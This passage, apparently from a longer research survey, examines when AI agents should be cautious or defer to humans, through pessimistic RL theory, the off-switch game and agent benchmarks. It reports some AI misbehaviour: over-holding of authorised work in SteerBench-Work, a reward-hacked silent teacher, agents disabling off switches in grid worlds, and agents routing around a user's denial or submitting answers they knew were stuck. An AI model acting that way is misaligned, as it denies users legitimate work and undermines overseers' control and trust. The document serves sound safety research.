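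The argument is weaker when mistakes do little harm. An agent that can safely experiment should often be optimistic and try uncertain actions, because it will learn something even if they go badly. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) studies the intermediate case, where an agent starts with fixed records and then gets some chances to experiment. Agents that learn only from fixed data can also be too pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) presents a method that reduces the excessive pessimism of earlier conservative methods and outperforms them on a standard set of tasks.

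### Planning for the worst plausible world

Counting past trips doesn't help an agent that rarely meets the same situation twice. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this case. It considers many world models, which are complete hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number β, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them:

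chosen policy = the π that maximises [the minimum of V(π, ν) over the plausible models ν]

Here V(π, ν) is the value of policy π if model ν is true. Suppose an agent is choosing between a familiar route and a new shortcut:

| | Model 1 (90% probable) | Model 2 (7%) | Model 3 (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the familiar route | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of the shortcut | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The shortcut has a higher average value than the familiar route, 0.84 against 0.69. An agent with β = 0.85 considers only Model 1 and takes the shortcut, while an agent with β = 0.95 also considers Model 2, in which the shortcut is a disaster, so it stays on the familiar route.

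Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event E, there is a possible world that matches the real one until E happens and gives no reward ever after. The agent's experience can't rule out this world, because E has never happened. If β, which sets how pessimistic the agent is, is high enough, the agent keeps this world in its plausible set, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else or, if every option looks that bad, hands the decision to a mentor, who could be a human or a policy already known to be safe. Because the proof covers any event that has not happened before, the designers don't have to list the disasters in advance.

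The probability of avoiding E in this way is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent first gave to the true world model, and c is how probable the disaster version was relative to the true one. If c × w is 0.001, the agent needs a β of 0.99999 for 99% assurance. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on the agent's starting beliefs, which designers would struggle to check. Letting the mentor act for a while first helps, because the agent can then start with more confidence in the true model.

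An agent can also be too pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which an agent that always assumed the worst did more harm than good. Their own agent avoids paralysis in theory, since its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. But it needs far too much computation to run with anything but very simple sets of models.

### Keeping options open

An agent can also protect itself against a badly written reward by avoiding actions that limit what it could do later. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and jamming a crate into a corner interferes with every goal that involves moving it. Turner and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Attainable Utility Preservation. The agent has its main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, it estimates how well it could do after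 taking action a, written Qᵢ(a), and after doing nothing, written Qᵢ(∅):

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

R(a) is the ordinary reward, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals with values of 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner changes them to 4, 8 and 3, a penalty of 9. Walking round the crate changes them to 9, 8 and 6, a penalty of 1. Each penalty is divided by 24, the sum of the three starting values, and multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, this lowers the reward by 0.25 for pushing and 0.03 for walking. The agent will push the crate only if pushing earns at least 0.22 more ordinary reward than walking round it.

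The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. An agent about to be switched off could achieve more of these goals by disabling the switch, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. In five small grid worlds, the full method avoided every side effect, including disabling the switch, while an ordinary agent caused side effects in three. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in the crate task.

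The result depends heavily on what the agent compares its action with, which researchers call the baseline:

| Baseline | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase, collected the reward, then put the vase back to be destroyed |
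| Doing nothing at the current step | No side effects in the five worlds |

The size of the penalty, set by λ, also matters. Finishing the task ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, and the adjusted reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Even the successful baseline assumes that doing nothing is acceptable. For a car on a motorway or an agent halfway through moving a database, a sudden stop may be the most harmful option, yet this method would not penalise it.

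### Learning when to ask for help

Designers can't always say in advance which action is safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent could work this out for itself. The agent saw images of handwritten digits and earned 1 point for naming the digit and nothing for a mistake. An eleventh action, which the researchers thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, which it had never seen.

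The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards, starting each from different random settings. The networks' predictions agreed for familiar digits and for the 0.25 reward for asking for help, but they often differed on which guess would be rewarded for a shoe. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew 20 of these networks and improved its policy against the one that gave it the lowest reward. For a shoe, almost any guess gets a low predicted reward from at least one network, while asking for help gets about the same predicted reward from all of them.

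When the researchers worked out a policy for each image separately, this agent asked for help with 2% of the digits, 68% of the letters and 89% of the clothing. The letters it treated as digits tended to look like digits, such as "o" and "s". An agent that relied on a single network rarely asked for help with anything. In a later task, help was available only for some images. When it was unavailable, the cautious agents did not ask for it and instead chose answers that would do little harm if wrong.

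The agent was less cautious when one policy had to cover all the new images at once, asking for help with 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. It also needed enough training data to become more cautious. With only 1% of the digits, making the agent more pessimistic didn't make it ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking reliably earns a reward.

A driving task tested decisions over many steps. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. These are toy tasks, and the method assumed that the agent already knew how its actions would change the world and was uncertain only about rewards. But they show that an agent can learn to be cautious without anyone labelling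 the cautious action.

### Golden handcuffs

Employees in "golden handcuffs" earn so much that they won't risk changing jobs. Ebtekar and Cohen apply the same idea to an agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its starting beliefs allow for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and believes it might suffer a huge loss.

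Suppose L is 100, a familiar plan reliably earns an average of 0.95, and a novel plan earns 1 unless it causes a permanent disaster. If the agent puts the probability of disaster at p, the novel plan is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p

This exceeds 0.95 only if p is below 0.05/101, or about 0.05%. If a disaster meant earning nothing instead of the imagined loss, the agent would accept any probability below 5%. The agent would also be less cautious if the familiar plan earned less. If that plan earned only 0.5, the agent would accept a risk of up to about 0.5%.

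The agent normally follows the plan with the highest expected value. If even that plan has a value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor until its confidence recovers. With L at 100, the agent must hand over when every plan carries at least a 2% chance of permanent disaster, because 1 − 101p reaches −1 when p is 2/101. The agent also hands over at random moments to learn from what the mentors do. In the version used for the proofs, the probability of starting a random handover falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

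Ebtekar and Cohen prove one result about capability and one about safety. The capability result limits the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than that mentor grows no faster than about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that would be at most 100 of the first 1,000 steps and 10,000 of the first million, so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero.

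The constants are large, though. The full bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one of its terms is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). No shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum over T steps can't exceed T anyway. With L at 100, that one term is larger than T until about 200 trillion steps have passed, so the bound is uninformative until then. A real agent might learn much faster, but the proof doesn't show that it would.

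The safety result concerns events that a computer program could recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own planning will never cause E before a mentor does. The agent starts with beliefs that cover every computable world and give more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. Among them are worlds where E brings a reward of −L forever, and they have a probability of at least roughly 2^(−K(E) − C). If L is large enough, even this small probability drags the value of any plan that causes E below −1. The agent acts on its own only when its best plan is worth more than −1, so it can't be following a plan that causes E immediately.

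Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. Even if C were zero, an L of 100 would cover only events that a six-bit program could recognise, and a 100-bit description would need an L of about 10^30. Raising L also weakens the capability guarantee, because the bound grows at least as fast as the square of L.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. No computer could run the agent exactly. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve something that its mentors can't. The safety result helps only if the mentors avoid the disaster. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

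### Conditional and uniform caution

In all these theories, caution depends on the situation. A pessimistic agent holds back more when it has less data, when plausible models disagree or when it has more to lose. We can call this conditional caution, as opposed to uniform caution, which is an equal readiness to refuse or ask for help in every situation.

Suppose an agent in the digit experiment names 98% of familiar digits correctly whenever it guesses. If it asks for help with 2% of them, it earns an average of about 0.97. If it asks for help with 89%, as the cautious agent did with clothing, it earns only 0.33. Two agents with these rates could be equally cautious about clothing, but the second asks for help with most of the digits it could have named correctly.

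A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a language model has the kind of caution these theories recommend. The existing evidence is not encouraging, since the models in Moon's experiments and in FlipAct hardly responded to how much was at stake, and other models refused more when they saw unrelated alarming words. To test for conditional caution, researchers would need to vary how reversible an action is and how much the agent knows, then check whether the agent holds back more when the action is harder to reverse or when it knows less.

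Conditional caution would not raise every safety score, either. Under these theories, an agent avoids outcomes it is unsure about, but a request for help with a weapon can be familiar and clearly dangerous. A pessimistic agent would refuse it only if its reward, its mentor or its past experience gave it a reason to. An agent could also ask for help with something new and harmless, as the digit agent did with shoes, and a safety test might count that as over-refusal. The theories therefore support checking before a risky, unfamiliar action more than they support refusing more requests in chat.

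### Pessimism in training language models

Language models are far from the idealised agents in these proofs, but training them raises a similar problem. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Some bad answers get high scores because the reward model's training data included nothing like them. In a form of reward hacking, the language model then learns to produce these answers, much as an agent might choose a route because of four lucky trips.

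Developers usually limit reward hacking with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show how this can fail. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Even under a fairly tight limit, the teacher learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, which often led the student to say nothing too. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the one trained under the looser of two limits 89% of the time. The teacher learned to be silent because of how replies were scored, though its silence might look like caution.

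Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, made the reward model itself pessimistic. Their method, PET, has a language model write several answers to each prompt and picks the one the reward model scores highest. It then trains the reward model to lower the scores of these top answers relative to ordinary ones while still fitting the human preferences, so an answer keeps a high score only if the preference data support it.

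They tested PET on summarising online posts, with another language model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person.

| | With the usual penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

When the researchers removed the usual penalty, pessimism prevented the collapse that otherwise followed, but the best result was hardly better than the ordinary method's. The models had only a billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would rule out good answers. Their summariser had no special tendency to refuse. Developers can therefore use pessimism to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward without making it refuse more requests.

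Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that asks for help when its models of a trusted person disagree. It considers several plausible models of what that person would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 20% and 80%. The agent takes the first action with probability 20%, takes the second with probability 30%, and asks for help the remaining 50% of the time. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

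Nobody yet knows how to build this efficiently for a large language model. A group of separately trained networks, like those in the digit experiment, might approximate it. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. If all the networks miss the same danger, they will agree and the agent won't ask for help.

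## When should an agent defer to a human?

Most of the agents in the previous section could ask for help or hand control to a mentor when they were unsure. Handing a decision to a human or other supervisor is called deferral, and it differs from refusal. Suppose an agent is clearing space on a company server and finds two folders called "Accounts". If it refuses to go on, the server stays full and the agent learns nothing. If it asks which folder the company still uses, it can get the information it needs to finish the job. But questions take up people's time, and people sometimes give the wrong answer.

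### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the decision to defer as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, who knows the action's true value but may still choose badly.

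Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. A human who always judged correctly would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human is right 90% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6.

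| | Robot is 60% sure the action is good | Robot is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 9.7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a judge who is right 90% of the time | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Defer to a coin toss | −1 | 4.9 |

Deferring helps because the human's answer depends on whether the action is good. A coin toss doesn't provide that information, and letting one decide is worse than stopping when the robot is 60% confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting or stopping, however confident the robot is. If the judge is fallible, a confident robot can do better by deciding alone. At 99% confidence, the human's mistaken vetoes of good actions lower the average payoff by 0.99, while correct vetoes of bad ones raise it by only 0.18.

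With these payoffs, the robot should defer to the 90% judge when its confidence is between about 18% and 95%. The range moves up as the bad outcome gets worse. If the bad outcome were worth −2,000 instead of −20, the robot should defer when its confidence is between about 96% and 99.9%, and stop when it is less confident. At 99% confidence, acting would be worth −10.1 and deferring 6.9. An agent that might erase the only copy of a database should therefore ask first, even when it is nearly sure that the action is right.

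Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of what it should do. Designers also can't make a robot safe just by making it very uncertain. Overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct, but a robot with too little confidence gets little done, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

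People may also judge good and bad actions with different accuracy. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this and show that the best choice depends on only five numbers:

value of deferring = p × g × gain − (1 − p) × b × loss

Here p is the probability that the action is good, g is the chance that the human approves a good action, and b is the chance that the human approves a bad one. The gain and loss are the average sizes of the good and bad outcomes.

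The original game takes the robot's beliefs as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot forms them from the human's choices, for example between risotto recipes. The human sometimes picks the worse of two similar options, and the paper proves that the robot will defer to such a human only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept a single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If answering is any burden to the human, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to one who never chooses wrongly.

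### Should a robot always do as it is told?

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the human approves or vetoes it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that receives orders. The robot infers what the human wants from all the orders so far, then decides whether to follow the latest one.

Blind obedience is the best policy only if the human always gives the best order. If the human makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of the human's preferences can do better, because it can recognise an order that doesn't fit the others, but it must sometimes disobey to do so. As it learns more, it eventually follows only the right orders.

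The result depends on the robot's model of what the human wants. If a delivery robot's model omits its owner's concern about noise, the robot might treat an order to avoid a quiet street as a mistake and disobey it. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out something the human cared about obeyed less than they should. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more, and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Since no one can yet give a robot a complete model of human preferences, Milli and colleagues recommend designs that err on the side of obedience.

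They also suggest a way for a robot to detect a faulty model. With one common method of estimating preferences, a robot should nearly always follow the first order it receives. If it finds reasons to disobey from the start, its model is probably missing something.

### Learning when to stop asking

A supervisor can't approve every step of a long task, so an agent has to learn which decisions it can make alone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these. A low average rate of mistakes is not enough, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each 99.9% safe, has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

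The agent assumes local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The first theorem shows that, despite this assumption, if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks to zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action. Asking about one region reveals nothing about the others, so the agent must guess in most of them, and the small risks accumulate.

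The second theorem also assumes that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes do little harm. The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. It asks the mentor at random moments and whenever the situation is unlike any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. As the number of steps grows, the rate at which the agent asks and its regret both shrink to zero. Regret here means how far the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's.

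The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may shrink very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on questions over T steps grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, that is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. A real agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers to describe. The agent might ask much less often than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

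Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in worlds where an action can permanently change what is possible later. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that starts with no knowledge can't tell which is which, but a mentor can show it. Under similar assumptions, they prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking for help falls to zero, without anyone resetting the world. As in Golden Handcuffs, the strength of the guarantee depends on how good the mentor is.

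### Telling language models to quit

Language models don't run these algorithms, but developers can tell them when to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* with 12 models, counting one twice (with and without extended reasoning). They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The users' requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two.

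The researchers compared three prompts. The baseline didn't mention quitting, and the second explicitly allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, unless it had a definitely safe way to proceed or find out more. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The third prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table compares the third prompt with the baseline for five of the models.

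| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The averages don't show the difference between proprietary and open models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness, while the open models gained 0.15 in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness. GPT-4o lost 0.31 in helpfulness.

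The scenarios also help explain why quitting had so little downside. Every request had a potentially dangerous gap, so an agent that quit was seldom wrong to do so. The experiment included no clear, safe requests, so it can't show how often the third prompt would make agents quit needlessly. The safety score also favours inaction, because an agent that makes no risky tool calls gets full marks.

GPT-5 scored close to Claude 4 Sonnet on safety, although it quit one-sixth as often and was almost twice as helpful. An agent can therefore be safe without quitting often, even in scenarios designed to cause trouble.

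Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a blunt response and that a better agent might ask a question. Their agents sometimes did both. In the Bitcoin example, the agent quit with a message asking the user which address was correct.

### Testing whether agents ask the right questions

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested when agents ask for help on 300 programming and database tasks. Human annotators had removed three to five pieces of essential information from each task or made them unclear. In one task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. The agent can't find or reliably guess the missing information, but it can question a simulated colleague, who answers only if the question concerns a real gap.

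Many gaps in a task become clear only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could only read the request.

The main score, Ask-F1, uses the same formula as R-Judge's F1. Recall is the share of gaps the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four each resolve a different gap and the rest are irrelevant. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is about 15%. Asking about everything scores badly, unlike calling every record unsafe in R-Judge, because there is no limit to the number of irrelevant questions an agent can ask.

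These are the results for the database tasks. A model solved a task if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, the models solved 67% to 85% with full information and at most 9% when they had to ask for missing details. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked about more of the gaps in the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Claude sometimes recognised the problem but failed to act on it. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

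Newer models do better. Scale Labs, which maintains the benchmark, lists scores of 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. All three exceed the best Ask-F1 in the original results, 57.5%, as well as every model's success rate in those results when it had to ask.

Developers can also train models to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 tasks, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model earned a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. Its precision and recall improved on new tasks, and it solved more of them. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa.

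This transfer is some evidence that knowing when to ask is a general skill, as we would expect if it were a disposition. But every task was missing at least three pieces of information, so the model may partly have learned to expect gaps. Adding tasks with no missing information would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

### Supervisors who stop paying attention

Human reviewers get tired, unlike the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a reviewer for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second reviewer is clicking "Approve" out of habit and misses a malicious action. Because of this problem, called approval fatigue, the system that asks more often can be less safe.

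The formula from Wängberg and colleagues shows how much fatigue can matter. In the example where the robot is 60% sure, an alert reviewer who approves 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones makes deferring worth 4.6. If the same reviewer, when tired, approves 99% of good actions and 80% of bad ones, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = −0.46, so the robot would do better to stop.

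Approval often fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what would happen to the files. Some cases involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, so a long record of approvals may reflect habit more than trust.

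Letting users write their own rules may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which kinds of action an agent had to ask about. The agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks, and participants had approved 133 of these when asked. They may have done so out of fatigue, or because they misunderstood the actions or didn't mind them.

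Approval fatigue is a reason for agents to ask fewer, better questions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity regard this fatigue as a core vulnerability. Alternatives to approving each action include reviewing the agent's plan before it starts and flagging the steps that can't be undone. The off-switch calculation supports this approach, because when an agent is nearly sure it is right, asking a fallible human helps only if a mistake would be very harmful.

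### Supervisors who know less than the agent

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, old or new. Only the user knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

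| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for approval without saying which code it has, the user should approve only on the new version, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, because running old-version code on the wrong version does little harm. Consulting a human is therefore not always worthwhile, even if the human is perfectly rational.

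Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, made it best for the assistant to defer less often. But if the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, it can safely leave the decision to the user. In the file example, the user would then approve only matching code, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, the best result possible. A good request for approval should therefore include what the agent has found. For example, "This script will crash an older computer. Which version do you have?" is much more useful than "Run this script?"

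### Asking to avoid blame

An agent or its developer could also ask for approval in order to shift responsibility to the user. If someone approves a command they don't understand and it wipes their files, the log will show that a human made the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human involvement is meaningful only if the person can independently see what the agent is doing.

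The off-switch game gives a reason to discount such questions. If the user will approve whatever the agent proposes, asking changes who gets the blame but doesn't make anyone safer, because deferring has exactly the same value as acting. In the example where the robot is 60% sure, that value is −2.

Deferral also requires the agent to accept the human's answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that current agents are designed to look for another way to do the task when a user denies permission. This is harmless if the user objected only to the method, but an agent has not deferred if the user refused to let it delete a folder and it then deletes the folder another way.

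Researchers who treat an agent's frequent questions as a sign of caution should check whether the agent could have found the answers itself, whether it explained the consequences, and whether it stopped when told no.

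## Are current agents too cautious or not cautious enough?

Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree, but both results can be true of the same model because they tested very different situations. In one, AI models blocked more than a quarter of the authorised actions put to them and let through almost none of the unsafe ones. In the other, when coding agents acted on vague instructions, more than half the time they changed the wrong thing or changed too much.

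### When the evidence clears an action

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests the decision an agent makes just before it does something with outside effects, such as sending an email or paying a supplier. In each of 106 scenarios, the model reads the user's request, the proposed action and the available evidence, such as policies, signatures and audit records, then decides whether to proceed or hold. Asking a question, requesting approval and escalating all count as holding. The right answer is to proceed in 56 scenarios and to hold in 50.

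Many scenarios recreate public incidents in which an automated system caused harm. Another 13, called mirrors, resemble such incidents, but the evidence shows that the action is authorised and safe. One pair comes from Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that wrongly billed people for welfare debts. In the first version, the agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices based on annual income divided by 26. The evidence includes a legal review finding that this method is unlawful. In the mirror, the agent has one notice to send, to a person who was overpaid AUD 2,840, and three separate services have approved the legal authority, the person's records and the procedure.

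Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 model conditions, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and took the majority decision from five trials of each scenario. All 30 correctly held the first batch of notices, but 24 also wrongly held the mirror. All 30 made the wrong decision on a mirror based on the Apple Card, in which an agent raises a customer's credit limit after signed fairness checks.

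| Type of scenario | Right answer | Number | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine risky actions | Hold | 25 | 99.5% |
| Famous incidents | Hold | 24 | 98.5% |
| Alarming features, but cleared by the evidence | Proceed (all) | 33 | 76.8% |
| Mirrors of famous incidents | Proceed | 13 | 63.8% |
| Authorised changes that look improper | Proceed | 6 | 45.6% |

Overall, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised work and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe work. The share of authorised work held ranged from 10.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning to 80.4% for GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning. More reasoning cut GPT-5.4 nano's rate to 44.6% but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 14.3% to 30.4%.

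Counting a hold as the response, the overall rates give a d' of about 2.9 and a threshold, c, of about −0.87. With this mix of scenarios, that threshold would be right if a wrongly allowed action were about 14 times as bad as a needless hold. Unsafe actions are much rarer in most workplaces. If they made up one action in a hundred, the same threshold would be right only if a wrongly allowed action were about 1,250 times as bad as a needless hold. Wiping a company's records might be that bad, but sending a mistaken calendar invitation would not be.

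The 28.1% does not estimate how often agents would hold ordinary work, because Serdar and Mertayak wrote 51 of the 56 "proceed" scenarios to tempt a model into holding. Half of the "hold" scenarios, by contrast, are routine. They acknowledge that the "proceed" scenarios may be harder. The system prompt may also have encouraged holding, because it tells models to ask when, for example, an action is external, sensitive or costly. A debt notice to a member of the public is arguably all three. Serdar and Mertayak did not test other wordings of the prompt.

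To check how much the results depend on the labels, three human raters also judged the scenarios. Their majority verdict matched the official label in 93 of the 106 (87.7%). Under the raters' labels, the models wrongly held even more authorised work (41.1%) and wrongly allowed even less unsafe work (0.36%). We would get these rates if the raters had let the agent proceed in 13 scenarios labelled "hold" and agreed with every other label.

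However, the gap between famous incidents and mirrors shrinks from 35 points to about 4 under the raters' labels. If the raters changed only "hold" labels, the mirrors' labels stayed the same, so the models' score on the famous incidents must have fallen. The drop would roughly explain the smaller gap if the raters had approved eight of the 24 actions that caused the original harm. In that case, either some descriptions don't make the danger clear or the raters missed it. The raters' labels strengthen the case that models hold too much, but weaken the case that models hold because a situation resembles a famous incident.

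In 17 scenarios, the test software had added a risk flag after matching words such as "eval" in the text, sometimes inside the name of an audit tool. Leaving out these scenarios lowers the rate of wrongly held work to 19.4% and raises the rate of wrongly allowed work to 1.25%. In every check, the models still erred mostly towards holding work.

Serdar and Mertayak are affiliated with the company AgentDock and present the benchmark as a tool for choosing and training models that approve agents' actions. They may therefore have a commercial interest in showing that current models do this badly. They published the scenarios, code and verdicts, so other researchers can check the results.

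### When the instruction leaves something out

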